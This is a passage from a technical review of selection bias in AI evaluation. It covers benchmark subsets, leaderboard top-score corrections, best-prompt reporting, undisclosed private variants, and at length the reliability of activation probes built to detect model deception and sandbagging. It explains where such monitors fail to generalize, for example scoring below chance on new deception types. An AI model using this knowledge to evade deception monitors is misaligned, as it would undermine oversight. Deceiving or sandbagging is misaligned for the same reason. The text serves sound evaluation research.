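The study reports savings of 80% to 99.9% for the adaptive method and 80% to 99.8% for fixed subsets. These ranges exclude HarmBench, where random items did as well, and SafetyBench, where the adaptive method never reached 0.90 but about 556 random items did.

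Using held-out models guards against bias from choosing the items, but not from choosing the subset size or method. Spagliardi and colleagues chose each subset size as the point where the held-out agreement curve first reached 0.90, then reported the agreement from the same curve. They also compared the methods on the held-out models and based their recommendations on that comparison. Averaging over many splits does not add new models, because the splits reuse the same 29 to 82 models in different roles.

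The study describes its subset sizes as conservative because it tested only a coarse grid of sizes, and a smaller subset might have been enough. This accounts for gaps in the grid but not for noise in the curve. For AIR-Bench, the difference between 0.91 and 0.73 is too large for this kind of selection to explain. The evidence for WMDP is weaker, since the difference is only between 0.90 and 0.86 and there are only 29 models in total. If the true correlation is 0.90, the correlation measured in any one group of ten models can easily fall anywhere between about 0.6 and 0.98, so the correlation for the next ten models may be much lower than the average.

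A stricter design would use one group of models to choose the items, another to choose the method and subset size, and a third to report the agreement. Putting ten of the 29 models in each of the last two groups would leave only nine for choosing items. An evaluator could instead fix the method and subset size in advance, perhaps using results from other benchmarks.

Even then, the claim would apply only to the models' ranking. A subset can rank models correctly and still give the wrong unsafe rate, as explained in the previous section.

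### When the next model is stronger

Random splits also make the held-out models resemble the training models, because both come from the same period and often from the same developers. In practice, an evaluator chooses items using existing models and then uses those items to test a new model, which may be better than any of the existing ones.

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested this difference with 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. Each method received complete results for a group of "source" models but results on only 50 items for each "target" model, then estimated the target's score on the full benchmark.

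When the source and target models were drawn at random from the same pool, every method beat the plain average of 50 random items on more than half of the benchmarks. The choice of items contributed little to this improvement. A regression that predicted the full score from 50 random items reduced the average error by 37%. Trying 10,000 random subsets and keeping the best in cross-validation reduced it by 42%, and the best earlier method, which uses item response theory, reduced it by 30%. In the speech-model study by Gan and colleagues, a similar search through random subsets did worse than no search. That study had 12 models to learn from, while Zhang, Dorner and Hardt had at least 63, which made the search by Zhang and colleagues less likely to overfit.

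The results were much worse when the source models were the weaker ones and the targets were the strongest. Most methods then failed to beat the plain average. Their accuracy depended on how closely a target's answers matched those of the source models, whereas the plain average worked about equally well whether or not the answers were similar.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found one exception, augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). It predicts the target model's result on every item from the source models' results, and then uses the predictions only to correct for an unlucky sample:

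estimate = average score on the sampled items + (average prediction over all items − average prediction over the sampled items).

If the method predicts an average of 62% on the sampled items but 60% on the whole benchmark, the sample was probably too easy, and the evaluator lowers the estimate by two points. Poor predictions make this correction less useful, but the estimate stays consistent because the evaluator drew the sample at random. The method modestly outperformed the plain average for similar and stronger models. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the true item scores and the sample is a small part of the benchmark, the variance falls by at most 25%, and the standard error by about 13%.

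These benchmarks measure accuracy, but safety items could fail in the same way. New models may all refuse the items that separated older models, yet fail on items that the evaluator discarded because older models always passed them. A random sample at least gives such failures a known chance of appearing.

Many comparisons of item-selection methods do not test this case. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) draws its training models from ten equal bands of the full-benchmark score to cover a wide range of behaviour. That is reasonable for learning which items matter, but it means most of the test models fall within the range of the training models.

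The problem also arises when researchers choose among whole benchmarks. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) finds that careful selection helps most when the budget allows only a few benchmarks, and that random selection is a reasonable fallback when it allows many. Accuracy fell for model families that the selection had not included, and the paper leaves open how quickly a selection goes out of date. It warns that developers might overfit to a narrow set and suggests running all the benchmarks periodically.

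### Correcting the top score on a leaderboard

A leaderboard reverses the roles: the items stay fixed and readers pick out a model. The score of the top model is then the largest of many noisy averages, just as the best category's rate was the smallest of 20. *SOTA or Luck?* by Xu and colleagues estimates this overstatement with an m-out-of-N bootstrap. For a leaderboard with N tasks:

1. Draw m tasks at random with replacement, where m is N to the power 0.9, rounded down. For 500 tasks, m is 268. Keep every model's result on each task that comes up.
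2. Compute each model's score on these m tasks and find the model that comes first.
3. Subtract that model's score on all N tasks from its score in the resample.
4. Repeat 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because a smaller resample has more noise than the full benchmark. Subtract the result from the published top score.

The same steps give a correction for second place, third place and so on. Models tend to do poorly on the same tasks, and keeping all the results for a task together preserves this correlation.

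The resamples are smaller than the benchmark because a small change in scores can reverse the ranking of tied models. If two models are equally good, one will still have a higher observed score by chance. An ordinary bootstrap, with m = N, reproduces that gap as if it were a real advantage, so the observed leader ranks first in too many resamples and the estimated overstatement is too small. Smaller resamples have more noise, so the accidental gap matters less. Xu and colleagues prove that using smaller resamples removes the leading part of the bias in large samples, under the idealized assumption that the models fall into groups of exactly equal ability, with clear gaps between the groups.

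The method adjusted the top scores on 14 benchmarks by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points, and seven of the adjustments exceeded one point. The size of the adjustment depended heavily on the number of tasks. It was smallest on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, and largest on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50 tasks and compared 81 models. Halving the expected overstatement takes about four times as many tasks.

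In a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix 500 real software issues, two of 173 systems tied for first place at 79.2%. The adjustment lowers both to 78.3%, a small change in absolute terms but a large one compared with the usual margins of victory. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated overstatement. RULER, the report format that Xu and colleagues propose, also shows how often each system ranks first in the resamples. The two leaders ranked first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third-place system in 26.4%. RULER puts 13 systems in a top group that the benchmark cannot put in order.

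The 78.3% figure is somewhat uncertain. It uses the average of the corrections for first and second place because the leaders are tied. The correction for first place alone is 1.12 points, and it would be 1.91 if m were N to the power 0.4. Xu and colleagues fixed the exponent of 0.9 before looking at the results. On every benchmark, it gave the smallest adjustment of the six exponents they tried. In their simulations, smaller exponents were clearly better only when all the models were tied.

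They also checked the method by splitting the tasks in half. The model that came first on one half scored lower on the other, and over 200 splits per benchmark the average error was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after. The 2.38 figure overstates the problem on the published leaderboards, because a half-sized benchmark has about 1.4 times the bias of the full one. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 to 0.18 points. The correction was less reliable on the two benchmarks with 50 tasks. It left 3.2 points of overstatement on LiveBench instruction following, and it lowered the top score on the airline part of Tau2-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, by 1.6 points too much.

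Researchers can also use splitting to estimate the correction. They average the winner's drop in score from one half to the other over many splits, multiply the average by √½ to allow for the smaller samples, and subtract the result from the winner's full-sample score. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, the raw top score was 1.41 points too high on average. Splitting reduced this bias to 0.06 points, and the bootstrap reduced it to 0.21. But the splitting correction varied more from sample to sample, so its typical error was 1.64 points, slightly larger than the bootstrap's 1.55. The typical error with no correction was 1.97 points.

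The correction can also be too large when the leader is clearly ahead. In a simulated comparison of two models with true scores of 50% and 60%, the winner's score had almost no bias, but the bootstrap still subtracted 0.18 points on average. The size of the correction also depends on whether it accounts for related tasks. The telecom part of Tau2-Bench has 114 tasks in three groups, and accounting for the groups raised the adjustment from 0.18 to 1.05 points. With only three groups, neither figure is very reliable.

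All of this concerns chance variation in which tasks the benchmark contains. The bootstrap treats each model's recorded answers as fixed, so it does not account for how those answers might vary from one run to the next.

### Applying the correction to safety scores

The 14 benchmarks cover software engineering, customer service, instruction following and similar skills. None of them measures safety, but top scores are often close on safety benchmarks too. In the data used by Spagliardi and colleagues, 19 of 77 models scored between 95% and 100% on HarmBench's 400 harmful requests. If all 19 had a true unsafe rate of 2.5% and their errors were independent, the lowest measured rate would average about 1.2%, less than half the true rate. The models face the same requests, so their errors are probably correlated and the real effect smaller. Still, a one-point error in a model's favor matters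 much more for an unsafe rate near 2% than for a score near 80%.

The bootstrap would remove only part of the bias in the example with 20 equal categories. Each category has its own 100 items, so the evaluator would draw 63 from each. In a normal approximation, the correction would average 4.4 of the 5.6 points needed, and the reported rate would average 8.8% instead of 10%. With real counts, the correction would be smaller. The categories that look safest have few unsafe answers to resample, and one with no unsafe answers has none in any resample, a problem that fresh items avoid.

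### Reporting the best of many prompts

Evaluators and developers also search for prompts. A model's score can vary considerably with the instructions it is given, and automated tuners can try hundreds of them. If the published score is the highest one found, that score is partly due to luck.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a reporting method called SIREN for this case. The tuner first finishes its search on its own set of items. The researcher then freezes a shortlist of candidate prompts and scores them on a separate pool of items:

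1. Split the pool at random into a scoring part and a held-out part.
2. Compute each candidate's score on the scoring part and turn the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. Take the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the held-out part.
4. Repeat with other splits (ten in the experiments) and average the results.

A softmax function gives candidate k, with score sₖ, a weight proportional to exp(sₖ/τ), where τ controls how strongly the rule favours high scores. The result estimates how well the model would do on new items if a developer picked a prompt at random using these weights as probabilities.

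The overlapping splits are not independent, so the spread between their estimates does not give a valid standard error. SIREN instead calculates how much each item contributes to the final estimate, both directly, when the item is in a held-out part, and indirectly, when it is in a scoring part and changes the weights. A multiplier bootstrap, like the one for Sup tests, turns these contributions into confidence intervals. It uses the same multiplier for an item across all models and tuning budgets, which makes comparisons between them valid and allows simultaneous confidence bands.

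This calculation requires weights that change smoothly with the scores. If the researcher took the top candidate in each split, one item could switch the choice between two nearly tied prompts, and that item's contribution would no longer be small or approximately linear. In simulations with near ties, 95% intervals based on the top candidate covered the true value only 89.8% of the time. With softmax weights, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%. Picking the top candidate also works when its lead is clear enough.

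Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with 11 open-weight models, two tuners and four tuning budgets. They compared each method's estimate with the performance of the softmax rule. The best prompt's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points too high on average, depending on the subject and tuner, while SIREN's average error ranged from −0.20 to +0.08 points. SIREN correctly indicated whether tuning beat the default prompt in 167 of 176 cases, compared with 109 for the best prompt's score.

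Most of this difference, however, comes from the choice of target. The experiments set τ = 1 and measure scores on a scale from 0 to 1. A prompt that scores 35% then gets only 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 25%, so the softmax rule is close to a plain average over the shortlist. A developer who deploys the best prompt should expect to do better than that average. For example, with one tuner and the smallest budget, the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on mathematics with both the default prompt and the best prompt on the shortlist, but 16.1% under the softmax rule. The study counts the best prompt's score as wrong here because it shows no loss from tuning, but a developer who used that prompt would apparently have lost nothing.

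The same paper also compares each method with its own target on fresh data. The average absolute error was 0.22 points for the best prompt's score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both gave the right direction in 165 of 176 cases. In these experiments, reusing the pool to choose a prompt caused little bias. The bias could be larger with fewer items or more candidates, and in the paper's simulations it grew with the number of candidates.

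A smaller τ would bring the softmax rule closer to what developers do. At τ = 0.01, a lead of one point multiplies a prompt's weight by 2.7, and a lead of ten points multiplies it by about 22,000. But a smaller τ also makes the weights more sensitive to each item, so the approximation needs more data.

The quantity being estimated matters even more in a search for attacks. Suppose one attack prompt makes a model give unsafe answers 40% of the time and another does so 2% of the time. With τ = 1, the softmax rule reports about 25%, but an attacker would use the better prompt and succeed 40% of the time. To measure how well the strongest known attack works, a safety evaluator should choose it on one set of harmful requests and report its success rate on another. SIREN's experiments provide no direct evidence about such searches, because the main ones use capability benchmarks and the further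 checks cover philosophy, economics and programming.

### Private variants and withdrawn scores

RULER needs the scores of all the competing models, and SIREN needs the whole shortlist, so neither can correct for candidates that a developer tested but never disclosed.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. They combined data on two million of these comparisons with an audit of 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They found that the Arena let a few companies test many variants privately, publish the best one's score and withhold the others. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

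If all 27 variants had been equally good, with independent errors, the best score would have been too high by about two standard errors. Real variants differ, and companies normally try several before a release. In simulations by Singh and colleagues, choosing the best of ten variants raised the Arena score by about 100 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants if scores are normally distributed. To the extent that this spread reflects differences in quality, choosing the best variant improves the product, provided that the company releases the variant it tested. Singh and colleagues note that this was not guaranteed, because the leaderboard model did not have to match the public one. They also submitted identical and nearly identical variants to measure how much a provider gains from several attempts.

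New votes on the chosen variant would remove the luck from its score, but the company would still have an advantage because private testing gives it more data on what Arena users ask and prefer. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model trained this way would keep its high score with new voters on Arena, even if it were no better elsewhere.

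Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a provider can test at once, for example to three. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that users saw one of their own models less often than those of larger companies.

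Their evidence concerns people's preferences between chatbots, so it does not show that companies withhold unfavourable safety results. It does show how important disclosure is. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants of a model on 100 harmful requests each and publishes the results of only one, which gave no unsafe answers. If the developer had chosen that variant before testing, the 95% upper bound on its unsafe rate would be 3.0%. Correcting for the choice among 27 raises the bound to 6.1%, but readers can make that correction only if they know about the other 26.

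## Selected probes

Probe studies can have unpublished variants too. Before reporting a single AUROC, a researcher has to choose:

- the layer of the model that supplies the activations
- the training data, including the wording of any instructions to be honest or deceptive
- the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that limits overfitting
- the pooling method, which turns the activations for many tokens into one vector, for example by averaging them
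- the threshold at which the probe raises an alarm
- the test set.

*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) describes a typical search for a probe over layers, four pooling methods and three strengths of regularisation. In a model with 32 layers, trying every combination would produce 384 probes from one training set. The researchers chose one by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a probe on four fifths of the training data and scores it on the remaining fifth. They then scored only the chosen probe on 152 separate samples.

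### The best of 50 probes

Take 50 probes that all have a true AUROC of 0.75, and test them on 100 deceptive and 100 honest transcripts. With n₁ deceptive and n₀ honest transcripts, the variance of a measured AUROC whose true value is A is

[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₀ − A²)] / (n₁n₀).

Q₁ is the probability that two random deceptive transcripts both score higher than one random honest transcript. Q₀ is the probability that one random deceptive transcript scores higher than two random honest ones. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, Q₁ and Q₀ are both about 0.62, and the standard error is 0.034.

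With independent errors, the best of the 50 scores is on average 2.25 standard errors too high. The researcher would report about 0.83, an overstatement of 0.08. In practice the errors are correlated, because all the probes score the same transcripts and often get the same ones wrong. The shared part of the error moves all 50 scores together, so it doesn't affect which is highest. If the correlation is 0.8, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − 0.8), which reduces it to about 0.035.

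A one-sided 95% lower bound should lie above the true value in at most 5% of evaluations. A bound that ignores the search lies above the true 0.75 in about 24% of evaluations even when the correlation is 0.8, and in 92% when the errors are independent.

### A Sup test for AUROC

A Sup test can correct the bound without setting any transcripts aside:

1. Train all 50 probes on other data, freeze them, and record each probe's score on every test transcript.
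2. Compute each probe's AUROC, Âⱼ, and its standard error, sⱼ.
3. Draw 100 deceptive and 100 honest transcripts at random with replacement. Recompute every probe's AUROC on this same resample, and call the results A*ⱼ.
4. Record the largest centred statistic, maxⱼ (A*ⱼ − Âⱼ)/sⱼ.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 10,000 times, and let c be the 95th percentile of the recorded values.
6. Report Âⱼ − c·sⱼ as the lower bound for probe j.

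In large samples, all 50 bounds are correct at once with 95% probability, so the researcher may pick any probe and report its bound. The researcher rejects the null hypothesis that no probe has a true AUROC above 0.7 if any bound exceeds 0.7.

Subtracting Âⱼ in step 4 leaves only the noise, and using one resample for all the probes preserves the correlation between their errors, as in the leaderboard bootstrap. In the example, c is about 3.08 with independent errors and 2.52 with a correlation of 0.8, compared with 1.645 for one probe fixed in advance. If several transcripts come from the same scenario, the researcher should resample whole scenarios. The 50 probes must include every probe the researcher tried on these transcripts.

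Rink and Brannath showed in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (2022) that a closely related method works for classifiers in general. They put the classifiers on a common scale by ranking each resampled score among the same classifier's other resampled scores, then take the highest rank in each resample. In simulations with evaluation sets of 100 and 150 cases, their bounds for AUROC were slightly conservative. The standard DeLong intervals missed the true value too often, even for a single classifier chosen on other data, so a clean sample split does not guarantee correct coverage at these sizes.

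When candidates are highly correlated, correcting for the choice among them can lower the bound very little. On a breast-cancer dataset with 175 evaluation cases, Rink and Brannath obtained a lower bound of 0.984 for one classifier chosen beforehand. Allowing for a choice among 11 or 22 classifiers gave 0.983 and 0.984 respectively, while a correction that treated the classifiers as independent gave 0.978 and 0.977. The classifiers were Lasso models that differed only in their penalty, so they made nearly the same errors. Probes from neighbouring layers may also make similar errors.

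### Compared with a held-out split

With a split, the researcher would choose the probe on 50 deceptive and 50 honest transcripts and test it on the other 100. The table shows average results for the 50 equal probes.

| Method | Reported AUROC | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| One probe fixed in advance, all transcripts | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Best of 50, held-out half | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Best of 50, Sup test, correlation 0.8 | 0.785 | 0.70 |
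| Best of 50, Sup test, independent errors | 0.83 | 0.72 |

The Sup test gives higher bounds here because it uses all the transcripts. However, it corrects only the bound, and the selected probe's AUROC remains inflated. The split gives an unbiased estimate, with a standard error of 0.048.

The full sample also makes the choice more reliable. If one probe has a true AUROC of 0.80, the other 49 have 0.75 and the correlation is 0.8, using all 200 transcripts picks the best probe about 85% of the time, while using 100 picks it just over half the time.

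Researchers can combine the two approaches by shortlisting promising candidates on the training data and then applying the Sup correction to the shortlist. In Rink and Brannath's simulations, this led to better final classifiers than evaluating only one, especially with small samples.

### When deceptive transcripts are scarce

Honest transcripts are usually easy to collect, but they cannot make up for a lack of deceptive ones. With ten deceptive and 1,000 honest transcripts, the standard error in the example is about 0.08, and 10,000 honest transcripts would barely reduce it. A split leaves five deceptive transcripts for the test and raises the standard error to about 0.11. With a correlation of 0.8, the average lower bound would be about 0.63 from the Sup test and 0.57 from the split. Normal approximations are doubtful with so few deceptive transcripts.

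If a probe separates the ten deceptive transcripts from all the honest ones, resampling fails as it does for a category with no failures, and exact bounds are again safer. If the researcher chose the probe and threshold in advance and the probe catches all ten, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate is 74%. If the researcher picked the probe from 50 after seeing the results, a Bonferroni correction lowers the bound to 50%. If the researcher chose the probe using five of the transcripts and it then catches all of the other five, the bound is 55%, and none of these bounds would be reassuring for a safety monitor.

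The threshold depends on the honest transcripts used to set it. If a researcher sets it just above the highest score among 100 honest transcripts, the expected false alarm rate is about 1%, but the true rate exceeds 3% about one time in 20.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) simulated this kind of scarcity in training in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. With between one and ten positives, adding hundreds or thousands of negatives raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam detection and 0.055 on MASK, compared with balanced training sets. For their main results, they fixed the probes' settings in advance, because someone with so few positives could not spare any for validation. But these averages cover only the five probe types with the highest AUROC, so some selection remains. They also tested the probes on a balanced set with plenty of labelled positives.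 A developer with three known cases of deception might be able to train a useful probe, but would have no comparable way to measure its performance.

### Choosing the layer

The most direct measurement of bias from choosing a layer comes from models of brain recordings. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, fitted a probe at each layer of six models, with and without pretraining, on three datasets. They compared choosing the best layer by test score with choosing it by validation score. Choosing by test score raised the reported score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In nine of the 36 cases, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the final one when chosen by test score but did worse when chosen by validation score.

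The 0.034 gap reflects both luck and imperfect validation. If the people in the validation data differ from those in the test data, validation can select a layer that really is worse for the test group. These differences could be large in one of the three datasets, which has only four test subjects.

Validation can also go wrong in research on deception probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested existing probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They generally held out part of each probe's training data and chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on it. For two probes on Llama 3.3 70B, this rule selected layers 4 and 5, which are unusually early. The researchers instead chose layers 22 and 36 using a separate dataset of deceptive role-play, consistent with the procedure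 the probes' original developers used. They disclosed the change, described it as an advantage for these two probes, and published the results for both sets of layers.

One of the two, RepE, is trained on factual statements that follow an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The other, self-description, compares the activations for "Yes" and "No" as answers to the question "Are you being deceptive?" The first two columns of results come from the character dataset. In "own prompt", each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so true answers follow an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones follow a character prompt. In "shared prompt", both kinds of answer follow the character prompt. In the last three columns, the true answer is the less likely one, contradicts a character's belief, or breaks a formatting instruction.

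| Probe and layer | Own prompt | Shared prompt | Less likely | Contradicts belief | Breaks instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepE, 4 | 0.645 | 0.472 | 0.493 | 0.551 | 0.520 |
| RepE, 22 | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Self-description, 5 | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.409 | 0.292 | 0.505 |
| Self-description, 36 | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

The early layers are near chance on most tests. For RepE, this is probably because the training instructions reveal the label, so even an early layer can separate the examples by their wording. The validation data contain the same instructions, so validation cannot detect this shortcut.

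The later layers give stronger but not consistently better results. Averaged over the five tests, RepE scores 0.54 at layer 4 and 0.52 at layer 22, while self-description scores 0.43 and 0.49. If the researchers had picked the better layer for each test, RepE would have averaged 0.62 and self-description 0.60, higher than either probe averages at either layer. They avoided this by choosing layers without using the five tests.

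The direction of a probe is another choice. Reversing the self-description probe at layer 36 would change its score of 0.196 to 0.804, but it would also change its score of 0.956 to 0.044. If a researcher can reverse probes after seeing the scores, there are twice as many candidates, and the Sup test should include both directions.

### Choosing the training prompt

Layers may matter less than the instructions in the training data. In the 2,000 probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 9B, the pair of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC. The layer explained 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5%, and the choice of tokens 0.6%. (They tried only three layers, all in the middle or later part of the model, so a search that included very early ones might give the layer a larger share.) They then fixed everything except the instructions and compared three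 ways of choosing them across ten deception datasets:

| Instructions | Data used for the choice | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Default from earlier work | None of the ten test sets | 0.689 |
| Best on average | 50 held-out samples from each of three datasets | 0.721 |
| Best for each dataset | The test data themselves | 0.797 |

The last row shows the best result from 16 probes, each aimed at one type of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. Natarajan and colleagues call it an after-the-fact ceiling, not an estimate of performance. Luck probably explains only part of the gain. On the MASK questions about known facts, with roughly 200 transcripts, the best score from 16 equally good probes would be too high by about 0.03 if their errors had a correlation of 0.8, and by 0.065 if the errors were independent. The actual gain on those questions was 0.323.

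A split-half check supports this. Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of each dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half, ten times per dataset. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The rankings on the two halves had an average correlation of 0.69, but only 0.20 on the MASK questions that ask a model to double down on a lie. The choice of prompt for that dataset is therefore unreliable, even though the reported AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.727. Correcting the 0.797 would require averaging the chosen probes' AUROCs on the halves not used to choose them.

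The 0.721 is free of this bias, but the choice behind it was noisy because each validation set had 25 honest and 25 deceptive samples, which gives a standard error of about 0.07 for an AUROC near 0.75. The paper lists only 54 transcripts for one of the three datasets. If that count includes the 50 validation samples, only four were left for the test.

Natarajan and colleagues also chose probes by deception type, without using any test scores. They generated a synthetic dataset for each of the 16 types and used it to test the probe designed for that type. The matching probe beat the default on 12 of the datasets and ranked in the top three on eight. Knowing the type of deception therefore helps, at least when a prompt has told the model to deceive in that way.

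### New kinds of deception

Splitting one dataset removes search error, but both parts still share the same scenarios, prompts and labelling method. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on 80% of a dataset and tested them on the other 20%, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The default probe, which was not trained on these datasets, averaged 0.689.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, measured a similar drop. They trained a probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on two insider-trading datasets and one on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms:

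| Test set | Trained on role-play | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirming a lie | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

They could recover much of the loss by restricting the probe to between 8 and 15 principal components, the main directions in which the role-play activations vary. They chose the components using labelled examples from the target dataset and scored each choice on held-out target examples. They still describe the results as an upper bound, because someone facing a new kind of deception would have no such labels. A language model that chose components from descriptions, without target data, raised the AUROC to 0.881 on the insider-trading reports but only to 0.662 on sandbagging.

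A probe with a perfect score on one test can fail on new data. On Gemma 4, one probe that von Klinski and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 1.000 when each answer followed its own prompt and 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Both tests used the same questions and answers. A random split of the first test would have made this probe look like the clear choice.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, also found probes that scored below chance. They asked the model whether its last response was deceptive and trained probes on the activations that followed. When trained on data from a different source, these probes had AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.54 on four test sets at an early layer. Training on half of each test set and testing on the other half gave AUROCs between 0.75 and 1.00. An ordinary probe at the same layer scored 0.14 on cases where a model denied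 hazardous knowledge, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive. The best layer also changed with the dataset. Moving to a deeper layer raised the ordinary probe's AUROC from 0.40 to 0.56 on one test set and lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 on another.

To test whether a probe works on new kinds of deception, researchers must hold out whole datasets and choose the layer, prompt and threshold without using them. The held-out data must also differ from the training data in more than topic. *Rift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for a probe trained on lies about geography and tested on lies about science and history. But all the lies used one template, which the probe may have learned to recognise, and the paper suggests holding out the format of the deception as a stricter test.

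*Latent Undertow* (2026) reports a larger test with 29 datasets, holding out each one in turn and training probes on the other 28 to detect intent. The best type of probe had a mean AUROC of 0.918 on the seven held-out datasets that contained both classes, compared with 0.998 on data like its training data. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across held-out datasets, but about 0.01 in ordinary cross-validation. Results depended far more on the held-out dataset than on the type of probe.

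For claims about new kinds of deception, the effective sample size is therefore the number of datasets. With 29 datasets and a standard deviation of 0.27, the average accuracy has a standard error of about 0.05, even though the test covered 168,440 examples. The mean AUROC on Yoo and Skapars's three test sets is 0.73. If they were a random sample of deception datasets, the 95% interval for the average across all such datasets would run from about 0.39 to 1. Ranking probes is hard for the same reason. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which studies probes for detecting cyber misuse, describes changes in the data as a continuing difficulty and cites large error bars as a reason not to recommend a single design.

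Held-out datasets can only represent kinds of deception that researchers already know how to produce and label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief to achieve something. A model that follows an instruction to play a liar may not be trying to mislead anyone, and some prompts seem to change what the model believes instead of making it lie. If the labels are wrong, a probe can pass on every held-out dataset and still miss the behaviour developers most want to detect.
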